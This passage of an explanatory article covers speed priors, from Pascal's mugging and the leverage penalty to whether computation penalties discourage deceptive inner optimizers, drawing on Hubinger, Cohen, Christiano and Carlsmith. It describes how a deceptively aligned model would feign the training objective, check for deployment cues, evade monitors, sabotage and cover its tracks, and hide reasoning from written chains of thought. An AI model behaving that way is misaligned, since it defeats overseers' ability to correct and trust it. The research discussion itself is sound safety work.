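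Christiano is tentative about what would justify such a penalty. We can't make predictions with hypotheses that take too long to compute, which might be a reason to ignore them. But that would justify a cut-off, in effect a maximum size for the universe, rather than a gradual penalty. He finds no comparable argument for penalising complexity, and says only that doing so has worked well for choosing between physical theories.

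### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson's answer to the mugging, as *Pascal's Muggle* presents it, is that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others. If at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one outcome, and at most ten such outcomes can decide a person's fate, then a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fate of N people. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, and it does not depend on how much computation a universe requires.

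This also stops the expected loss from growing with N, but the leverage penalty and S treat some hypotheses very differently. A distant region with 10^(10^100) inhabitants whom nobody here can affect incurs no leverage penalty, but it is extremely improbable under S if all those lives have to be computed.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that no evidence could overcome a prior this small. Suppose the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives and opens a fiery portal in the sky as proof. Believing the offer would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than anyone's senses could provide. A physicist would also have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the data if it implied that our descendants could create that many people.

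Smaller stakes cause no such trouble. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would be responsible for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome this prior, and ordinary experience supplies that much quickly. For larger stakes, he suggests that a mugger's importance could depend on the strength of the evidence, regardless of how many lives the mugger names. He finds this unsatisfactory, but sees no better prior than one that combines a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

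The speed prior S has the same problem with evidence, and in more cases. A physicist who used S would have to reject the dark energy theory even if nobody alive today could affect whether those people came to exist.

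## Whether speed penalties disfavour deceptive inner optimizers

AI safety researchers have taken up the idea of penalising computation in the hope that it would make training less likely to produce AI systems that behave well only until training ends. In this literature, "a speed prior" usually means any such penalty, and few of the proposals use Schmidhuber's formula.

### Inner optimizers and deceptive alignment

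Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on an objective they have chosen. They do not write the algorithm that the finished network runs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would follow if this algorithm were itself an optimizer, one that searches through possible plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. A network that compares many plans and carries out the best one is an inner optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

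An inner optimizer's objective may not match the one used in training. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. A network that seeks out red objects scores as well as one that seeks out doors, and the difference appears only when the doors are blue.

That mismatch is accidental, but a network can also hide a mismatch on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that makes five runs through a small grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible across the five runs. Only the first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B during training, it is corrected and always heads for A afterwards. An agent that goes straight to B therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs and then switches to B reaches it three times.

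Deceptive alignment requires the agent's objective to extend beyond the next correction, or the agent would have no reason to avoid one. The agent also needs some model of what training rewards, and it must expect the threat of correction to end.

### The argument from speed

A deceptive agent has to work out that it must go to A now to reach B later, and it has to check whether training is over. An agent that simply aims for A can skip both steps. If training favoured programs that compute less, the honest agent would have an advantage.

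Hubinger and colleagues thought that a time penalty might discourage inner optimizers altogether, because searching through plans takes longer than following ready-made rules. But they also call it a "double-edged sword", because if an inner optimizer does arise, the penalty favours objectives that take little computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than reacting to pain. An AI system could similarly end up with an objective that is quicker to compute than the intended one, and could then go wrong in new circumstances without deceiving anyone.

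The size of the honest agent's advantage depends on the form of the penalty. Under Levin complexity, deceptive reasoning that makes a program 10% slower adds only log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, which shortening the program by one bit more than offsets. Under S, a saved bit counts for even more. Both measures would therefore usually favour a deceptive program that is even slightly shorter than the honest one. To prevent this, a penalty has to penalize small amounts of extra computation much more heavily.

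### Agents inside a prior

Deceptive agents could also be a problem for a predictor that contains no neural network. A short program can simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life eventually evolves. The inhabitants might infer that someone elsewhere is using part of their universe as a source of predictions. They could supply accurate predictions until the user relied on them, then change one to influence the user's world. M does not penalize programs for long computations, so this program is at no disadvantage, and it might even be shorter than one that only predicts.

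In 2019, Michael Cohen proposed an AI design with a speed penalty meant to exclude such programs. The AI works with a human operator in a sealed room and can earn no more reward once the door opens, so it should have nothing to gain from influencing the world outside. For this to work, the AI must not adopt a model of the world that contains scheming agents. Cohen's draft multiplied each model's weight by β, a number slightly below one, for every computation step the model was allowed in an episode. If β = 0.999 and a model takes 10¹⁵ steps, a 10% slowdown adds a penalty of about 140 billion bits, compared with 0.14 bits under the speed prior.

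Cohen argued that a program that simulates agents using some prediction method must be slower than one that runs the method directly. The speed penalty would only have to outweigh any saving in length among models that predict equally well, not differences in accuracy.

Commenters doubted that the agents would be much slower. Specifying a good prediction method directly could take far more bits than specifying an agent that would invent one. If the program also let the agent write code for the underlying machine and hand control to it, the method would then run at full speed, and the only extra computation would be the agent's own reasoning. That computation might still rule out a program that has to evolve a whole civilisation, but perhaps not one that contains a simple artificial scientist. Cohen replied that general-purpose systems tend to be slower than specialised ones, and that not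 every machine lets a running program execute new code at full speed. Choosing a machine without that ability might help.

A steep penalty also disfavours accurate models that are slow to run. At the same β, an accurate simulation that takes 10¹⁵ steps starts more than a trillion bits behind a model that computes almost nothing. The AI would have to rely on rough, fast models for a very long time.

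Paul Christiano also found a loophole. The draft penalized the computation used to run a model but not the computation used to construct it, so a short program could do an enormous amount of computation in advance and produce a model with the answers already in a table. The penalty would hardly affect this model because it would run fast. Cohen conceded the point and suggested penalizing construction too.

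The published version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), penalises memory instead of time. It proves that, under its assumptions, the AI eventually reaches human-level intelligence without seeking power outside the room. It offers only informal arguments for the period before that.

### Are minimal circuits safe?

An alternative to adjusting the penalty is to accept only the program that uses the least computation. In 2018, Christiano considered whether this would be safe by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain a hostile optimizer. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates without loops.

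Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a hostile optimizer. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer is always yes during training, one can replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit is smaller and no longer computes whether to predict well. This argument is hard to turn into a proof, partly because "hostile optimizer" has no precise definition. The optimizer's reasoning might also be so entangled with the useful computation, perhaps by cryptographic means, that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller honest circuit might still exist, even if nobody could find it. Hubinger and colleagues made the broader, speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an inner optimizer of any kind.

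In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, published later in 2019, Hubinger argued against Christiano's hope. The argument starts with a set of tasks and the smallest circuit that achieves a given average score on them. Hubinger assumes that this circuit learns, meaning that for each task it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then follows it. Hubinger also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one task.

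The next step is to combine all the tasks into one. Each run of the combined task starts in a state from one of the original tasks, chosen at random. It keeps that task's actions, outcomes and rewards, and no action leads from one task to another. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is therefore its average score on the original set, so the smallest circuit that scores well enough is the same as before. That circuit behaves deceptively when a run starts in the bad task.

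Requiring a small circuit limits the computation the search uses, but it doesn't make the search look for policies that need little computation. The search that uses the least computation might try short programs first, which brings back the preference for simplicity that the speed penalty was supposed to counter. To avoid this, the outer process would have to produce a search that applies the same speed penalty to whatever it finds, a property Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee".

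One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property of a circuit. It also doesn't need the assumption that the circuit learns. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial, so the two claims are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and explained that the details about learning were there to make its assumptions plausible.

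The case against minimal circuits therefore depends on whether learning is the most efficient solution. A table of ready-made answers grows with every task, whereas a learning algorithm stays the same size. If a learning circuit needed a billion gates and each stored answer needed 10,000, the table would be larger beyond 100,000 tasks. But another commenter pointed out that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct solution, which might well be faster. Hubinger replied that it is hard to imagine a much better way to find the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function than searching downhill step by step. The commenter agreed that a plain table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat learning.

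Christiano came to find Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but asked whether the search for small circuits was causing the deception or was only an "innocent bystander". If a speed penalty is safe wherever it applies, developers could try to apply it to the inner search as well, which Hubinger's construction does not rule out.

### Combining speed with simplicity

Neural network training already seems to favour simple solutions, so any speed penalty would act alongside that preference. The anonymous post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three kinds of program that might result.

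The honest program stores a description of the training objective, or a close substitute, and pursues it. A second program stores the same description along with a different objective of its own, and checks whether it is still in training, for instance by looking for evidence that someone has factored RSA-2048. The extra objective and the check make it slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so penalties on length and on speed both disfavour it. The third program stores only a very simple objective of its own, which makes it shorter than the honest program. It is also slower, because in every episode it has to work out again that it must pass training and what training rewards.

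Whether the honest program scores better than this last deceptive program depends on how heavily running time is penalised relative to program length. Suppose storing the training objective takes 100 bits. Under Levin complexity, the deceptive program would still score better if it ran a trillion trillion times slower. If the penalty were instead one bit for every thousand steps, it would score worse once its extra reasoning took more than 100,000 steps.

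The anonymous author guesses that storing a useful fact normally takes fewer resources than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before finding the right one. In computer chess, a few years of better heuristics have improved play as much as an exponential increase in computing power. This shows that stored knowledge can save a great deal of time, but not how much computation a given amount of it saves in neural network training. The author also describes the intuition as vague.

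An ordinary feedforward network performs the same operations on every input whatever it has learned, so training cannot shorten its running time. The post therefore suggests passing each input through the network repeatedly, starting with very few passes and adding more only until performance is good enough. The honest program should reach that level with fewer passes than the deceptive one.

Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), objects that such a limit leaves spare time on easy inputs. If the hardest task needs 100 steps and an easy one needs ten, a limit of 100 leaves 90 steps for scheming during the easy task. A penalty on the average number of steps would discourage this. Colognese suggests penalizing each extra pass, or adding output layers partway through the network and rewarding early answers, but only sketches these methods and does not test them.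 A network that was already deceptive might also delay an essential part of its calculation to gain more time.

Memory would weaken any of these penalties. A system that can store conclusions between episodes has to work out only once that it should comply with the training objective, so the extra computation per episode becomes negligible.

### The cost in performance

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger agreed that deceptive models are at a disadvantage on speed, but he thought they had the advantage on simplicity. A capable model needs to understand the world and make plans whatever its objective is. An honest model must also specify the training objective, or at least where to find it, which may be complicated, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term objective and work out the training objective for itself.

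Hubinger expected simplicity to matter more than speed, because a strong speed penalty would be "extremely uncompetitive". His evidence was an experiment with language models of different sizes on a translation task. As the models grew, their errors on new data fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak came at about the smallest size that could fit the training data almost perfectly. A developer who chose the smallest model that fitted the data would therefore have chosen the worst one. Hubinger's explanation was that real-world data tend to have simple descriptions, which are not necessarily quick to compute.

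This is good evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits. It is weaker evidence about running time, since two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in depth, and the deeper one needs more steps in sequence. It also provides little evidence about mild penalties. Filan and colleagues' prior penalises running time and still predicts well, but a 10% slowdown again adds a penalty of only 0.14 bits. A penalty that leaves performance intact may be too mild to stop deception, and it is hard to tell whether one strong enough to stop it would reduce performance too much.

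Colognese suggests keeping a strong penalty and rejecting models that fail on separate test data. A commenter objected that most models that passed would still be little more than tables of answers, with just enough extra entries to pass the test.

### How large the speed costs are

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify both sides. He imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it takes ten steps to conclude that it should play along with training, this uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. On the other side, he estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network. He thinks it would be strange if the smaller saving in parameters outweighed the larger use of computation.

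The comparison assumes that training penalizes a given percentage increase in computation about as much as the same percentage increase in parameters. Levin complexity would reverse the result, because making a program 0.1% slower adds about 0.0014 bits, while a million parameters would add a million bits even at one bit each. Nobody has shown that training follows either rule. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and notes that it may not apply to networks that can do the extra reasoning in parallel or store its conclusion.

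Deciding to play along may also be the part of deception that takes the least computation. A deceptive system has to keep checking whether it could escape human control, and its developers may be setting traps. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police often try to trick people into revealing such plans. Sabotaging the developers' work would take further effort, since the system would have to cover its tracks. Better monitoring would therefore increase the computation that deception requires, even if the speed penalty stayed the same, though a system far more capable than its monitors might still do all this easily.

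Carlsmith thinks the penalty for the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler objective. But both effects are small enough that other choices, such as when to stop training, could matter more.

These comparisons concern the finished model, and they matter most if training reliably finds the best solution by some fixed standard. In his talk, Hubinger also considered whether the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things. Researchers have trained copies of the language model BERT on identical data and found that some generalised very differently. If this is typical, a network might become deceptive because a small change to its existing objectives improved its score at the right moment, even if a faster honest solution existed. Other experiments suggest that training tends to end with the same simple solution whatever path it takes, and Hubinger leaned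 slightly towards that view.

### Penalising written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering use more computation on some inputs than others, so developers can directly penalise the length of the reasoning. Hubinger suggested that penalising length could act as a penalty on average computation. Deception would then be wasteful on easy inputs, but it might still be the easiest way to get a good score on hard inputs, which need long reasoning anyway.

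A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different penalties on the length of their reasoning, then compare how often they behave deceptively when they see no sign of being watched. The test would have to measure what the models do as well as what they write. Hubinger warns that a model can leave its real reasons out of the text, because the network also performs computation within each step that produces a word. If a length penalty made deceptive plans disappear from the written reasoning, the model might have stopped making them, or it might be making them within those steps, where the penalty does not apply.
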